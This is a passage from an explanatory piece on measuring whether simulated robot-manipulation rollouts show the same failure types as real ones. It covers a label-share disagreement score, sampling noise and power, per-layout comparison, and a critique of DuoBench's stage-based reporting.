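where sₖ is the share of simulated rollouts with label k and rₖ is the share of real ones. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two settings have no labels in common. In the example with the bowl and the mug, D is (0 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 2, or 0.4, although the success rates are equal.

Some disagreement will occur by chance. Even if the true shares were 60%, 20% and 20% in both settings, D would average about 0.07 with 100 rollouts in each. Running the real trials twice would show how much the robot's behaviour varies between real runs. The formula given earlier for comparing two success rates also works for a single type of failure. With 80 rollouts in each setting, the chance of detecting a difference between wrong-object rates of 20% and 40% is about 80%, and detecting smaller differences takes many more rollouts.

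Because the layouts are matched, researchers can also check whether the simulated and real robots make errors in the same scenes. If the simulated robot takes the mug in one set of layouts and the real robot takes it in a different set, D could be 0 even though the simulation can't predict which scenes cause errors. A table comparing the simulated and real labels for each layout would show this. With several policies, researchers could also calculate the correlation for the wrong-object rate alone.

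In *DuoBench*, Jülg and colleagues divided each of 11 simulated tasks into stages and recreated four of the tasks on a real robot, where people record the stages by hand. For each stage, they report how many of the rollouts that reached it went on to the next, with a confidence interval. They also report that simulation revealed the same failure modes as the real experiments, which is encouraging evidence that a simulation can show where in a task a policy will get stuck. But the stages record only how far the robot got, so a robot that misses the right object can stop at the same stage as one that picks up the wrong object. Recording the first object each arm moves would distinguish these two failures.
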